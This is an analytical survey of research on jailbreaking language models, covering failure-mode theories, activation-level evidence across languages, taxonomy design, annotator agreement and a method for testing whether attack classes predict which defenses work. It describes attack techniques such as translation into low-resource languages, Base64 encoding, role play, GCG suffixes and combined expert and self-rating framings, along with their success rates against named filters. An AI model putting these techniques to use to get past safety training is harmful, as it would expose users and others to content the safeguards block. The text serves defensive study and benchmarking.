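Analysts can attribute any successful jailbreak to either competing objectives or mismatched generalization after the fact. Whenever a model answers a harmful request, its safety training has failed to generalize to that input. The model has also followed an instruction instead of refusing, so one objective has overridden another. Because both explanations fit every success, no successful attack could show either to be wrong, and they explain little about why a particular attack worked.

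The two failure modes explain something only if they make predictions that could turn out false. Wei and colleagues' altered attacks tested such a prediction, since the plain greeting could have worked as well as the enthusiastic phrase. Another test is to try inputs that safety training can't have covered. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, criticize earlier studies of mismatched generalization for using fixed or narrow transformations. They use language games, which change the form of a text while keeping its meaning recoverable, and add custom games. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests in a known cipher, but a newly invented game will almost certainly be missing from the safety data. It would count against mismatched generalization if models reliably refused harmful requests in such games while handling harmless ones competently.

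### Evidence from combined attacks

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, present an attack on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as support for mismatched generalization. The attack combines three elements: a request for harmful and harmless responses side by side as teaching material, an expert role for the model, and a requirement that the model rate its confidence in its own answer. They hypothesize that safety training has taught the model to handle each element separately but not together.

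They tested seven categories of harm with ten prompts in each.

| Elements | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Comparison and expert role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Expert role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Comparison and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The reported rates are category counts expressed as percentages, so the gap between 14.3% and 71.4% is four categories. They aren't comparable with rates that other papers calculate over individual requests. The table also reports a result for only one element by itself, so it can't show that the model resists the expert role or the self-rating alone. The self-rating might account for most of the effect.

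Even if the combination effect is real, it doesn't support mismatched generalization over competing objectives as the explanation. Shida and colleagues define competing objectives as strengthening a model's drive to be helpful, and give requests "for educational purposes" as an example. The side-by-side comparison in their own attack uses this framing. They also suggest that several demands at once use up the reasoning the model needs to judge safety, but they don't measure anything inside the model that would show this. The study is evidence that combinations can beat single techniques on one model, but not that the two failure modes are distinct.

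Wei and colleagues had found the same advantage for combined attacks three years earlier. If the advantage keeps appearing, defenders should test combined attacks, whatever the reason for it.

### Evidence from prompt features

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, looked for prompt features that cause jailbreaks. They combined 100 templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o and several open models from 2023 and 2024. They labelled the prompts for 37 features, such as the number of steps in the task, the amount of background information and whether the prompt gives a character admirable traits. A neural network then learned a graph of which features influence which kinds of response.

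Pan and colleagues sort attacks into three families: encryption, which hides sensitive text; hijacking, which changes the task or forces certain wording; and setting, which assigns identities and circumstances. These are closer to prompt strategies than to failure modes. Pan and colleagues report that an admirable character and more task steps contribute to jailbreaks across all attack types, which may mean that the families don't each exploit a different weakness.

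If these attack families share causes, that would count against schemes that treat them as separate, but it wouldn't do much to show which of Wei and colleagues' two failure modes is involved. A task with many steps might compete with refusing (competing objectives), or it might be unlike anything in the safety data (mismatched generalization).

The evidence for the study's causal claims is also weaker than 35,000 attempts suggest, because most of the features belong to the template and there are only 100 templates. The graph links the same main features directly to harmful answers and to answers with warnings, and four of the five also appear among the main causes of refusals. The list therefore identifies features that affect how a model responds, but does not show that they make it more likely to comply.

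As a check, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data to break the link between features and responses, then trained the network again. The number of connections in the graph fell from 213 to 78, which shows that the original graph reflects real patterns in the data, though not necessarily causal ones. Changing the features gives better evidence of causation. They trained a model to strengthen the features in weak prompts, and report that this raised attack success considerably on public benchmarks.

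### Evidence from inside models

A more direct way to test why a model fails is to examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction among these activations. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues then found a separate direction for harmfulness, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

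Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) use this distinction in *Minionese* to study jailbreaks in 18 languages, which they group into four tiers by how much training data exists. Tier 1 includes English and Spanish, and Tier 4 includes Yoruba and Zulu. They took 385 harmful requests, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and changed both in four ways: translating them, translating only the sensitive part, writing the translation in another script, and translating back and forth repeatedly. They tested three open models from Meta, Alibaba and Cohere, each with seven or eight billion parameters.

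Translation succeeded against Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 8% of requests in Tier 1 and more than 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. Changing the script succeeded on 99% of requests in Korean but on none in French, although both languages have plenty of training data. Wei and colleagues' scheme would put all of these attacks under mismatched generalization, so the class covers attacks that behave quite differently. The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because Ifebi and colleagues count every answer as a success unless their judge classes it as a refusal.

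To look inside the models, they calculated a refusal direction from English requests:

r = (average activation when the model refuses − average activation when it complies) / length of that difference

They treat the model as refusing when the activation's component along r exceeds a threshold. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations. Chance-level accuracy suggests that the activations don't contain a usable signal of harm, while high accuracy on requests the model answers anyway suggests that the signal is there but doesn't lead to refusal.

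In Tiers 1 to 3, probes separated harmful from harmless requests well, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the models still answered many harmful requests in Tier 3. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell to near chance in the models' later layers, so the harm signal itself had weakened.

This supports the existence of distinct internal failures, but they don't match competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Both occur with translated requests, the standard example of mismatched generalization, so safety training can fail to generalize at more than one point. A model may not detect the harm, or it may detect it without connecting it to a refusal. The second failure resembles competing objectives because the model complies despite having the information it needs to refuse, but translation adds no rival goal. Ifebi and colleagues don't discuss Wei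 and colleagues' modes, and their distinction is better understood as a different way to divide the failures.

Sorting jailbreaks by why the model fails might also be a better guide to repairs. Ifebi and colleagues argue that developers have to fix failures in the lowest tier by improving how the model detects harm, because strengthening refusal won't help if nothing triggers it. They haven't tested such a repair.

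The division is less clean than this summary suggests. Ifebi and colleagues classified each language at each layer of the models and found that most cases were mixed, a few in Tier 4 were failures to detect harm, and none were pure failures to refuse after detecting it. In two of the models, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal across languages (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68), but in the third the correlation was positive (+0.53). Also, the probes show only that a classifier can extract the difference between requests from the activations, not that the model uses it.

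Ifebi and colleagues propose a third failure for requests in which only the sensitive part is in another language. They suggest that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies the language it is handling. The explanation is plausible, but so far it rests on success rates, mainly the finding that the attack kept working across all four tiers. The probe results they present are for full translation.

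Researchers disagree about why safety fails in the rarest languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models still represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. This fits the Tier 3 results in *Minionese* but conflicts with the finding that the harm signal itself collapses in some Tier 4 languages. Success rates can't settle the disagreement, because both accounts predict harmful answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally against relying on success rates, because they merge several causes of failure into one number, and proposes a statistical model to separate those causes.

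Mismatched generalization also depends on the assumption that a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training doesn't cover. That assumption is weaker in languages with little training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that models are less safe in these languages and follow instructions less reliably. Some of the jailbreaks that studies count as successful there may therefore be poor or confused answers that don't refuse, which would make the gap between ability and safety look larger than it is.

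Training experiments suggest that safety isn't stored separately for each language. Ifebi and colleagues cite two examples. Poppi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to be unsafe in one language also made it less safe in others, and that only about 20% of its parameters were involved. Upadhayay and Behzadan jailbroke a model by fine-tuning it on harmless text in a new language. If languages share a mechanism for refusing, trained mostly on English data, a translated request probably succeeds because it fails to activate that mechanism.

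## Writing rules that put each attack in one class

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can each explain almost any jailbreak, so two analysts who accept both ideas may still label the same attack differently. Schemes based on access or prompt strategy have the same problem. Designers try to prevent it with placement rules, which are written criteria for deciding which class an attack belongs to.

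Maple and colleagues describe in detail how to write such rules for jailbreaks. MLCommons released their paper in February 2026 as version 0.7 of its jailbreak work, with a note that it was not a benchmark release. The paper contains a classification, the method used to build it, and advice on building a benchmark from it.

### Six requirements

A benchmark has to sample attacks in a balanced way, label each one, report success rates by class and compare results across years. Maple and colleagues derive six requirements from these tasks. A leaf is a class at the lowest level.

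| Requirement | What it means | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Prompt-only scope | Cover only manipulation of a single prompt to a working model | A benchmark mixes jailbreak prompts with poisoned training data, so nobody can tell which caused a failure |
| R2. Mechanism first | Make the top division by how attacks get past safeguards | Encoded and reworded requests both count as "policy evasion", which hides which defense failed |
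| R3. One leaf per prompt | Put each prompt in exactly one leaf | A prompt counts in several classes and inflates coverage |
| R4. One splitting rule per branching point | Use a single criterion to separate the branches there | Levels split by intent, format and strategy, so a new attack has no clear place |
| R5. Runnable classes | Tie each class to prompts that testers can run | Nobody can turn a class like "indirect reasoning abuse" into a test |
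| R6. Coverage | Include every major family of bypass | A benchmark tests role play and omits attacks behind many real failures |

Maple and colleagues checked eight earlier frameworks against this list. None met more than three of the six requirements, and their own scheme met all of them. They wrote the list for their own purpose, so the comparison mostly shows that the earlier schemes were designed for other purposes.

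### Drafting from both ends

Maple and colleagues first decided to base every division on how the attacker changes a single prompt to make the model break its limits. They then searched four databases for work from 2015 to 2025 and added curated lists from GitHub, because some jailbreaks circulated among practitioners before papers described them. They recorded reusable kinds of attack rather than individual prompts.

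Next they drafted a tree from the top down, using existing schemes and practical experience. They then tested it from the bottom up by placing every collected attack in it, and flagged any attack that fitted several leaves or none, and any leaf that had become too broad.

To fix a problem, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged classes only if that failed. Every split needed an "axis sentence" stating what separates the branches. After each change they classified the whole collection again, because attacks that had fitted before may no longer fit the new boundaries.

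When an attack still doesn't fit, the procedure is to describe what is new about it, look for other attacks that use the same trick, and add a trial branch. The branch stays only if it explains more than the old tree did. One example is a possible branch for prompts that exploit the limit on how much text a model can take in.

The drafting stops when a full round of placement meets five conditions:

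- The tree needs no new branch.
- No class needs splitting or merging.
- No two classes describe the same mechanism.
- Every leaf has at least one real attack.
- Every collected attack fits exactly one leaf.

Other conditions require judgment. The tree has to stay a manageable size, make distinctions that practitioners understand, and cover current attacks well enough.

Not every scheme requires a real attack in every leaf. Shvets (2026) built a scheme of 507 leaves from 932 studies, and 106 of those leaves come from reasoning about possible threats instead of from data. Empty leaves can point testers to attacks that nobody has tried. But without attacks to classify, nobody can check whether two people would apply an empty leaf the same way.

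The last stopping condition is weaker than it looks. Maple and colleagues excluded both studies that described an attack too vaguely to place and prompts in which no single technique dominates, which removed many of the hardest cases before the test. They also tested the tree on the attacks that had shaped it. It would be a harder test to set some attacks aside before drafting the tree and place them only at the end.

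### Four families, eight categories, seventeen leaves

| Family | What the attacker does | Main contrast within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning | Plain edits or edits made for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | Hides or transforms the request through codes or formats | Unicode tricks or structured wrappers such as JSON |
| Overt carriers | Openly tries to displace the rules | Direct orders to ignore them or role play and templates |
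| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of the prompt to get the request through | Framing the context or assembling fragments |

The tree divides these families into eight categories and the categories into seventeen leaves. In the perturbation family, plain perturbations divide into small character changes and local rewording. Transfer perturbations divide into adversarial triggers, which are strings found by systematic search, and paraphrases built to work on many requests.

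Maple and colleagues want class membership to depend only on what someone can observe in the prompt, but the split between plain and transfer perturbations doesn't meet that standard. A plain perturbation is a person's edit to a particular request. A transfer perturbation comes from an automated process, and the attacker means to reuse it. An annotator who sees only a reworded request can't tell who or what reworded it, or why.

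PAIR shows how this could cause disagreement. If one of its prompts gives the target a character to play, the text fits overt carriers. But the prompt also came from automated rewriting, which suggests transfer perturbation, and Maple and colleagues list "algorithmic prompt-search procedures", a fair description of PAIR, under composition and ordering. Adding a rule that classifies prompts by their visible text, regardless of the method that produced them, would settle the matter.

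The classification also depends on whether prompts or attacks are being sorted. Version 0.7 requires each prompt to have one leaf, while *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps the tree unchanged and gives each implemented attack one leaf, chosen by its dominant mechanism. PAIR may write a role-play prompt for one request and one with a disguised purpose for the next. Version 0.7 would put these prompts in different leaves, but v1.0 would put them in the same leaf because they come from the same attack.

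### What to do with composite attacks

According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attackers usually build a jailbreak from several techniques, which it calls "primitives". The rule for composite attacks, which combine features of two or more classes, therefore affects a large part of any collection.

Maple and colleagues put attacks that fit several classes in the dominant one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* has a separate class for such mixtures, and Zhou and colleagues give them several labels.

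The choice of class for an attack that uses two techniques changes the results, even when everyone agrees on which techniques each attack uses. In an invented set of 100 attacks, 60 use only role play and 20 use only encoding, and 10% of each group succeed. The other 20 use both, and 50% of them succeed. If those 20 count as role play, the success rate is 20% for role play and 10% for encoding. If they count as encoding, it is 10% for role play and 30% for encoding.

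| Rule | Role play | Encoding | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant class, with role play taking the composites | 80 attacks, 20% succeed | 20 attacks, 10% succeed | – |
| Dominant class, with encoding taking the composites | 60 attacks, 10% succeed | 40 attacks, 30% succeed | – |
| Mixed class | 60 attacks, 10% succeed | 20 attacks, 10% succeed | 20 attacks, 50% succeed |
| Several labels | 80 attacks, 20% succeed | 40 attacks, 30% succeed | – |

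Assigning each attack only to its dominant class means that each attack appears once and the counts add up to 100. But the two versions of this rule lead to different conclusions about which technique works better, even though the techniques work equally well alone. A reader of either version would miss that the attacks work because they combine the techniques.

The dominant technique is also hard to identify. Maple and colleagues define it as the main mechanism that gets the unsafe request past the model's safeguards. The text alone doesn't reveal that mechanism, which can vary by model even for the same prompt. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Base64 encoding was the strongest part of one combined attack on GPT-4 but hardly worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

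A mixed class keeps attacks that combine techniques out of the single-technique figures, and the class counts still sum to the total number of attacks. Readers learn little from the figure for the mixed class itself, because it groups attacks as different as role play with encoding and translation with a GCG suffix. The class also tends to grow as attackers learn to combine techniques.

Giving an attack several labels preserves the most information, but the class shares no longer add up to 100%. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, the shares of curated injection templates in each of the six classes add up to about 191%. Classes also share some attacks, so their success rates aren't independent.

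The rules affect how many attacks count as composites. *SoK: PIAtlas* reports that only 38% of its curated templates carry a single class. But it assigns its instruction-manipulation class to any text that contains a plain command, and 99% of the templates contain one. A command with a persona added therefore counts as two classes, though many people would simply call it role play.

A reasonable compromise is to record every technique and derive a single label only where a report needs one, using a published order of priority. Readers can reconstruct the other rows in the table from the full sets of labels, but they can't identify all the techniques in a composite attack from its dominant label. The order of priority will be partly arbitrary, but this does less harm than leaving each annotator to judge which technique is dominant, because readers can see the order and undo its effect.

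### Rules for the boundaries

Annotators often disagree about borderline attacks because definitions usually describe only the typical members of a class. Maple and colleagues therefore give each leaf of their taxonomy a definition, cues for including or excluding an attack, and at least one standard example. *SoK: PIAtlas* gives each class a test that annotators can apply to the text without guessing the attacker's intent.

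Annotators apply those tests in a fixed order. They decode any hidden text first, because they can't judge an instruction they haven't read. Next they look for imitation of trusted formats, constraints on the answer, invented situations and reasons to comply, and finally for manipulation of the instruction. A persona stated inside a fake system message passes two of the tests, so it gets two labels. The one-leaf rule of Maple and colleagues would require an annotator to decide which feature dominates or leave the prompt out.

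Short rules then settle the cases that keep coming up:

| Two similar features | How *SoK: PIAtlas* separates them |
|---|---|
| A claim of authority | In a fake tag or tool result, it imitates a source. In ordinary prose, it is social engineering. |
| A role | A role for the model changes the situation. A role that the writer claims is social engineering. |
| Pressure not to refuse | Forbidding a refusal constrains the answer. Arguing against one is social engineering. |
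| A purpose | A purpose in the real world is social engineering. A fictional world changes the situation. |

People could reasonably draw any of these lines elsewhere. For consistency, the lines must be set, and an annotator must be able to apply them by reading the prompt. When two entries within a class both fit, the more specific one applies.

Notes on which features don't change an attack's label are also useful. *Jailbreak Foundry*, for example, counts an attack as single-pass even if a helper model writes the prompt, as long as the attack doesn't search among candidates. Without that note, an annotator might see a second model and assume a search.

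### Measuring agreement

The way to find out whether the rules work is to have two people label the same attacks separately. The share of labels they agree on is a poor measure by itself, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 attacks into role play and encoding, each puts 50 in each class, and they give 80 attacks the same label. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said role play for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the attacks and encoding for another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and

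κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

They achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A negative kappa would mean that they agreed less often than chance predicts.

The same 80% can be good or worthless, depending on how many classes there are and how evenly the annotators use them.

| How both annotators use the classes | Chance agreement | κ when they agree on 80% |
|---|---|---|
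| Two classes, half the attacks in each | 50% | 0.60 |
| Seventeen classes, used equally | 6% | 0.79 |
| Two classes, 90% of the attacks in one | 82% | −0.11 |

The last row matters for jailbreaks because collections often have most of their attacks in one class. Almost all the prompts that Liu and colleagues sorted involved pretending, so an annotator who wrote "pretending" every time would nearly always be right on that question. A report of agreement should give kappa, the raw percentage, and the number of attacks in each class.

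Maple and colleagues treat agreement between independent annotators as a precondition for meaningful results, but the checks they describe while building the tree consist of repeatedly placing their own collection in it. MLCommons's summary of the release calls the labelling deterministic and gives no agreement figure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* discusses agreement between raters on whether model answers are harmful, not on how to classify attacks. Two people outside the project could test this directly, with little effort, by labelling the same few hundred prompts using only the guide.

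Zhou and colleagues had all three authors label each of their 43 methods independently, settle disagreements by discussion, and then revisit the borderline cases. This probably improved the final labels, but those labels don't show how often the three had disagreed, which someone applying the scheme alone needs to know.

Cohen's kappa assumes one label per attack. When attacks can have several labels, *SoK: PIAtlas* uses micro-F1, which is twice the number of labels that two annotators share, divided by the total number of labels they gave. Its first author labelled 300 records without seeing a language model's labels for them. Micro-F1 between the two sets of labels was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques.

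Those scores are high, but micro-F1 does not correct for chance. Since 99% of the curated templates carry the instruction class, an annotator who gave every template only that label would score about 0.68. The human annotator had also helped to design the scheme. The result is good evidence that a language model can follow the author's reading of the rules, but weaker evidence that independent annotators would reach the same labels.

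### Three attacks under five schemes

The labels in this table are those the surveys give, and AutoDAN is again the version that uses a genetic algorithm.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Access, then how the attacker makes the prompt | White-box, gradient-based | Black-box, prompt rewriting | Black-box, generation by a language model |
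| Dong and colleagues | Access | White-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Xu and colleagues (their access label) | Access | White-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Zhou and colleagues | Weakness exploited | Implicit pattern, prefix dependency | Implicit pattern, attention dilution, prefix dependency | Implicit pattern, attention dilution |
| *SoK: PIAtlas* | What the text does | Usually obfuscation | No label, because genetic search is a search method | No label, because PAIR is a search method |

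Some of these labels differ because the schemes sort by different principles. The same GCG attack can need the model's weights, produce a string that looks like obfuscation, and exploit the model's tendency to build on its own opening words. "White-box" describes the access an attack needs and "obfuscation" describes its text, so the two labels are compatible, and more careful labelling won't merge them. Labels for AutoDAN and PAIR are missing for the same reason. *SoK: PIAtlas* sorts text, so an annotator would label each prompt these methods produce and ignore how they found it. A database can keep a separate field for each principle.

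Surveys also classify attacks differently because their rules differ. Yi and colleagues put each attack in one class, so they must choose between rewriting and another class for AutoDAN, while Zhou and colleagues can assign it three types of vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues also list AutoDAN twice, once for direct attacks and once, labeled black-box, for prompts transferred to another model. They list GCG only once, though attackers transfer its suffixes too. A written rule on when to count a transferred attack separately would make the entries for AutoDAN and GCG comparable.

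The remaining differences come from how people read the attack or the definition. Yi, Dong and Xu all classify AutoDAN by access but disagree on the label. AutoDAN relies on response probabilities, which favors the white-box label, and checking its paper or code would settle the question.

Zhou and colleagues' decision to label GCG as an implicit pattern also seems to depend on how they read the definition. That type covers human habits that the model has absorbed, but the strings GCG finds needn't resemble any human habit, so someone else applying the same definition could easily leave the label off.

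When two classification schemes label the same attack differently, an analyst can look for the cause by asking whether both labels could be true. If so, the schemes probably classify by different principles. If the labels conflict but everyone agrees on what the attack does, the schemes have different rules for assigning classes. If people disagree about what the attack does, or about what a definition covers, they need to check the source.

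### Signs of a bad scheme

A large "other" class is easy to spot, and it means that many attacks have nothing in common except that they don't fit the principle the designer chose. Maple and colleagues forbid catch-all classes, but a designer can get the same effect by leaving awkward attacks out of scope, so a survey should report how many attacks it excluded and why. A class that holds nearly every attack is also a problem. The instruction class in *SoK: PIAtlas* may be accurate, but it covers 99% of templates, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

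Classes that rest on a single paper are another warning sign, because their definitions tend to copy one method's details, and a later attack fits only if it shares them. Small collections make this more likely. By Zhou and colleagues' count, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted 17 attacks into six classes, an average of fewer than three per class. *SoK: PIAtlas* requires a new top-level class to recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, work in a way that no existing class covers, and call for a different kind of defense. A quick check is to define the class without naming the attack that inspired it.

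Classes at different levels are harder to notice because each may look sensible on its own. In a list containing "obfuscation", "Base64" and "black-box attack", the first is a class, the second is a member of that class, and the third describes the attacker's access. A Base64 prompt sent to a closed model fits all three, so two annotators could label it differently without either making a mistake. Writing the axis sentence reveals the problem, because no single criterion separates the three.

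## Testing whether a class predicts which defense works

Clear placement rules help two analysts put an attack in the same class, but the class may still not be useful to a defender. A defender wants to know whether a filter that stopped other attacks in a class will also stop a new one. Several studies have run many attacks against many defenses, and their tables can be used to check this.

### The held-out test

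The test hides one attack's result, predicts it from the rest of its class, and checks whether the class gave a better prediction than no classification at all. For a single defense, the steps are:

1. Measure each attack's ASR with and without the defense, using the same model, requests, judge and number of tries.
2. Convert each pair of rates into a reduction, (ASR without − ASR with) / ASR without. A reduction of 1 means that the defense stopped every success, and 0 means that it stopped none.
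3. Hold out one attack. Predict its reduction as the mean reduction of the other attacks in its class, and record the size of the error.
4. Predict the same attack's reduction again as the mean of all the other attacks, whatever their class.
5. Repeat this for every attack and average each kind of error.
6. Calculate skill = 1 − (class error / overall error).

A skill of 1 means the classes predicted every reduction exactly, and 0 means they didn't help. If the skill is negative, the defender would have done better to ignore the classes.

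Step 2 uses the share of successes that a defense removes, because attacks start from different success rates. A defense that cuts an attack's success rate from 16% to 3% has stopped most of the successes, although the drop is only 13 percentage points.

This example applies the test to invented figures for one filter and six attacks, with attacks 1 to 3 in one class and attacks 4 to 6 in the other.

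| Attack | Reduction | Prediction from its class | Error | Prediction from all others | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.075 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mean | | | 0.05 | | 0.48 |

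The skill is 1 − 0.05/0.48, or about 0.90. Suppose another scheme puts attacks 1, 2 and 4 in one class and 3, 5 and 6 in the other. The overall error is still 0.48, but the class error rises to 0.53 and the skill falls to −0.11. The first scheme would help someone choose this filter and the second would not, even if both were equally easy to apply.

The test needs at least two attacks in a class, because it predicts each attack's result from the others in its class. It also needs a defense that affects some attacks more than others. If a filter stops every attack equally well, the overall mean is already a good prediction. When there are few attacks, a meaningless grouping can score well by luck. To check for this, one could shuffle the attacks many times among classes of the same sizes and recalculate the skill each time, which would show how often a meaningless grouping scores as well as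 the real one.

### JailbreakRadar: 17 attacks in six classes

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 attacks on nine models, from Vicuna and Llama 2 to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They used 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation drawn from five companies' usage policies. They classify each attack by whether it changes the question and, if it does, how the attacker produces the new prompt.

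| Class | How the attack works | Attacks | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | Uses a popular prompt from JailbreakChat | AIM, Devmoderanti, Devmode v2 | 43–62% |
| Obfuscation-based | Disguises the request | Base64, Zulu (translation), DrAttack (fragments and synonyms), Combination (Base64 plus rules for the answer) | 16–63% |
| Heuristic-based | Searches by mutation, random search or genetic algorithm, usually from a handwritten prompt | AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, LAA (the random search attack) | 58–87% |
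| Feedback-based | Improves a prompt using gradients or scores | GCG, COLD, PAIR, TAP | 45–65% |
| Fine-tuning-based | Trains a separate model to write the prompts | MasterKey, AdvPrompter | 34–56% |
| Generation-parameter-based | Keeps the question and changes the sampling settings | Generation exploitation | 68% |

Without a jailbreak, models answered the questions 42% of the time. Many of the questions were on subjects that models often discuss anyway, such as political campaigning. Strongly trained models sometimes refused more often when a jailbreak was added. Llama 3 answered 39% of the plain questions but none that used AIM, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the well-known template itself.

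GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer on three criteria. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, counted an answer as a success only if it added something to the question, gave the attacker what they asked for, and contained some of the requested content. That version's judge matched human labels on 95% of 640 answers.

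Chu and colleagues then tested 16 of the attacks under eight defenses, leaving out generation exploitation, the only member of its class. They concluded that heuristic-based attacks reach high success rates but are easy to stop, and suggested that researchers give them lower priority. With all eight defenses in place, the success rates of the three heuristic-based attacks fell to 0%, while PAIR's was 16%, TAP's 19% and DrAttack's 36%.

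### Applying the test to their figures

Chu and colleagues don't calculate skill, but their published rates are enough for the test. The next table gives the reduction for four of the defenses, calculated from the rounded rates. Prompt Guard and Llama Guard are Meta's classifiers. Erase-and-check deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety check on what remains.

| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
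|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 100% | 48% | 95% | 0% |
| Devmoderanti | 100% | 70% | 91% | 0% |
| Devmode v2 | 100% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Combination | 0% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Zulu | 3% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| DrAttack | 10% | 6% | 8% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 49% | 99% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 98% | 31% | 48% | 0% |
| LAA | 100% | 43% | 93% | 0% |
| GCG | 79% | 33% | 19% | 84% |
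| COLD | 13% | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| PAIR | 13% | 28% | 48% | 0% |
| TAP | 9% | 23% | 46% | 0% |
| MasterKey | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | 15% | 47% | 29% | 0% |

For Prompt Guard, predictions based on an attack's class have an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.48 for predictions based on all the other attacks. The skill is 0.57, so the classes help a good deal. Predictions from the human-based and heuristic-based classes are almost perfect.

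The other classes are worse predictors. Prompt Guard stops 79% of GCG's successes but only 9% to 13% of those of the other feedback-based attacks. The fine-tuning-based class does not predict the outcome at all, since its two members lose 100% and 15% of their successes. The experimental set-up explains much of this gap. MasterKey's code was not available, so Chu and colleagues took AIM and rewrote it with the best template from the MasterKey paper. The prompt they tested was therefore close to a human-written one.

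The perplexity filter stops most of the successful GCG and Zulu attacks and none of the others. GCG and Zulu are in different classes, and each is the only attack in its class that the filter affects, so the skill of predicting from class is −0.07. The filter responds to how improbable the text is, but the scheme groups attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt.

### The same attacks under other groupings

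The same measurements can be used to test several schemes, because regrouping the attacks doesn't change the reductions. The table below, again calculated from the published rates, compares three groupings of the 16 attacks. The access column separates black-box attacks from the rest, using Chu and colleagues' labels. The last column separates the seven attacks that start from an existing jailbreak prompt (the three human-based prompts, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, LAA and MasterKey) from the other nine.

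| Defense | Range of reductions | Skill of Chu and colleagues' classes | Skill of access | Skill of existing prompt or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0–100% | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard | 0–70% | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0–62% | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Erase-and-check | 0–100% | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity filter | 0–87% | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20–89% | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

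The table leaves out two defenses that barely worked on any attack and so left little variation for a class to predict. OpenAI's moderation tool removed at most 14% of any attack's successes, and a safety reminder added to the prompt removed between 9% and 24%.

Access has no predictive skill for any of the six defenses. This fits the earlier comparison of Llama Guard on two black-box attacks and is stronger evidence because it covers 16 attacks. A meaningless grouping should produce small negative values like these, because a class mean is based on fewer attacks than the overall mean and is therefore a little noisier.

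Grouping attacks by whether they start from an existing prompt predicts the effects of Prompt Guard and erase-and-check better than Chu and colleagues' classes do, even though it has only two classes. Chu and colleagues' explanation for Prompt Guard is that attacks built on a fixed set of starting prompts produce similar text, which a classifier can learn to recognise. But they noticed the pattern in these same results, so a skill of 0.81 overstates how well the grouping predicts. A fair test would apply it to attacks that weren't in the study.

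A scheme's usefulness can also change when a defense improves. The first Llama Guard stopped none of the successful Base64, Combination or Zulu attacks and only 6% of the successful DrAttack ones, so the obfuscation-based class predicted the guard's effect well. Llama Guard 3 stopped 81% of the successful Base64 attacks but only 20% of the Zulu ones. Partly because of this gap within the class, the skill of the classes fell from 0.52 to −0.08.

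Rounding affects these figures slightly. Base64 succeeded only 16% of the time without a defense, so a rounding error of half a percentage point in its success rate with the defense changes the calculated reduction by about three points. The averages also cover different models, which is a larger concern. Chu and colleagues ran AutoDAN, GCG, COLD and AdvPrompter only on the five smaller open models, but ran most other attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and PaLM 2 as well.

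### Seven types by dominant mechanism

Xu and colleagues' systematization, published in May 2026, sorts attacks into seven types. It assigns any method that could fit several types to the one that matches its dominant mechanism.

- Logprob-based attacks choose their inputs using signals such as token probabilities or gradients.
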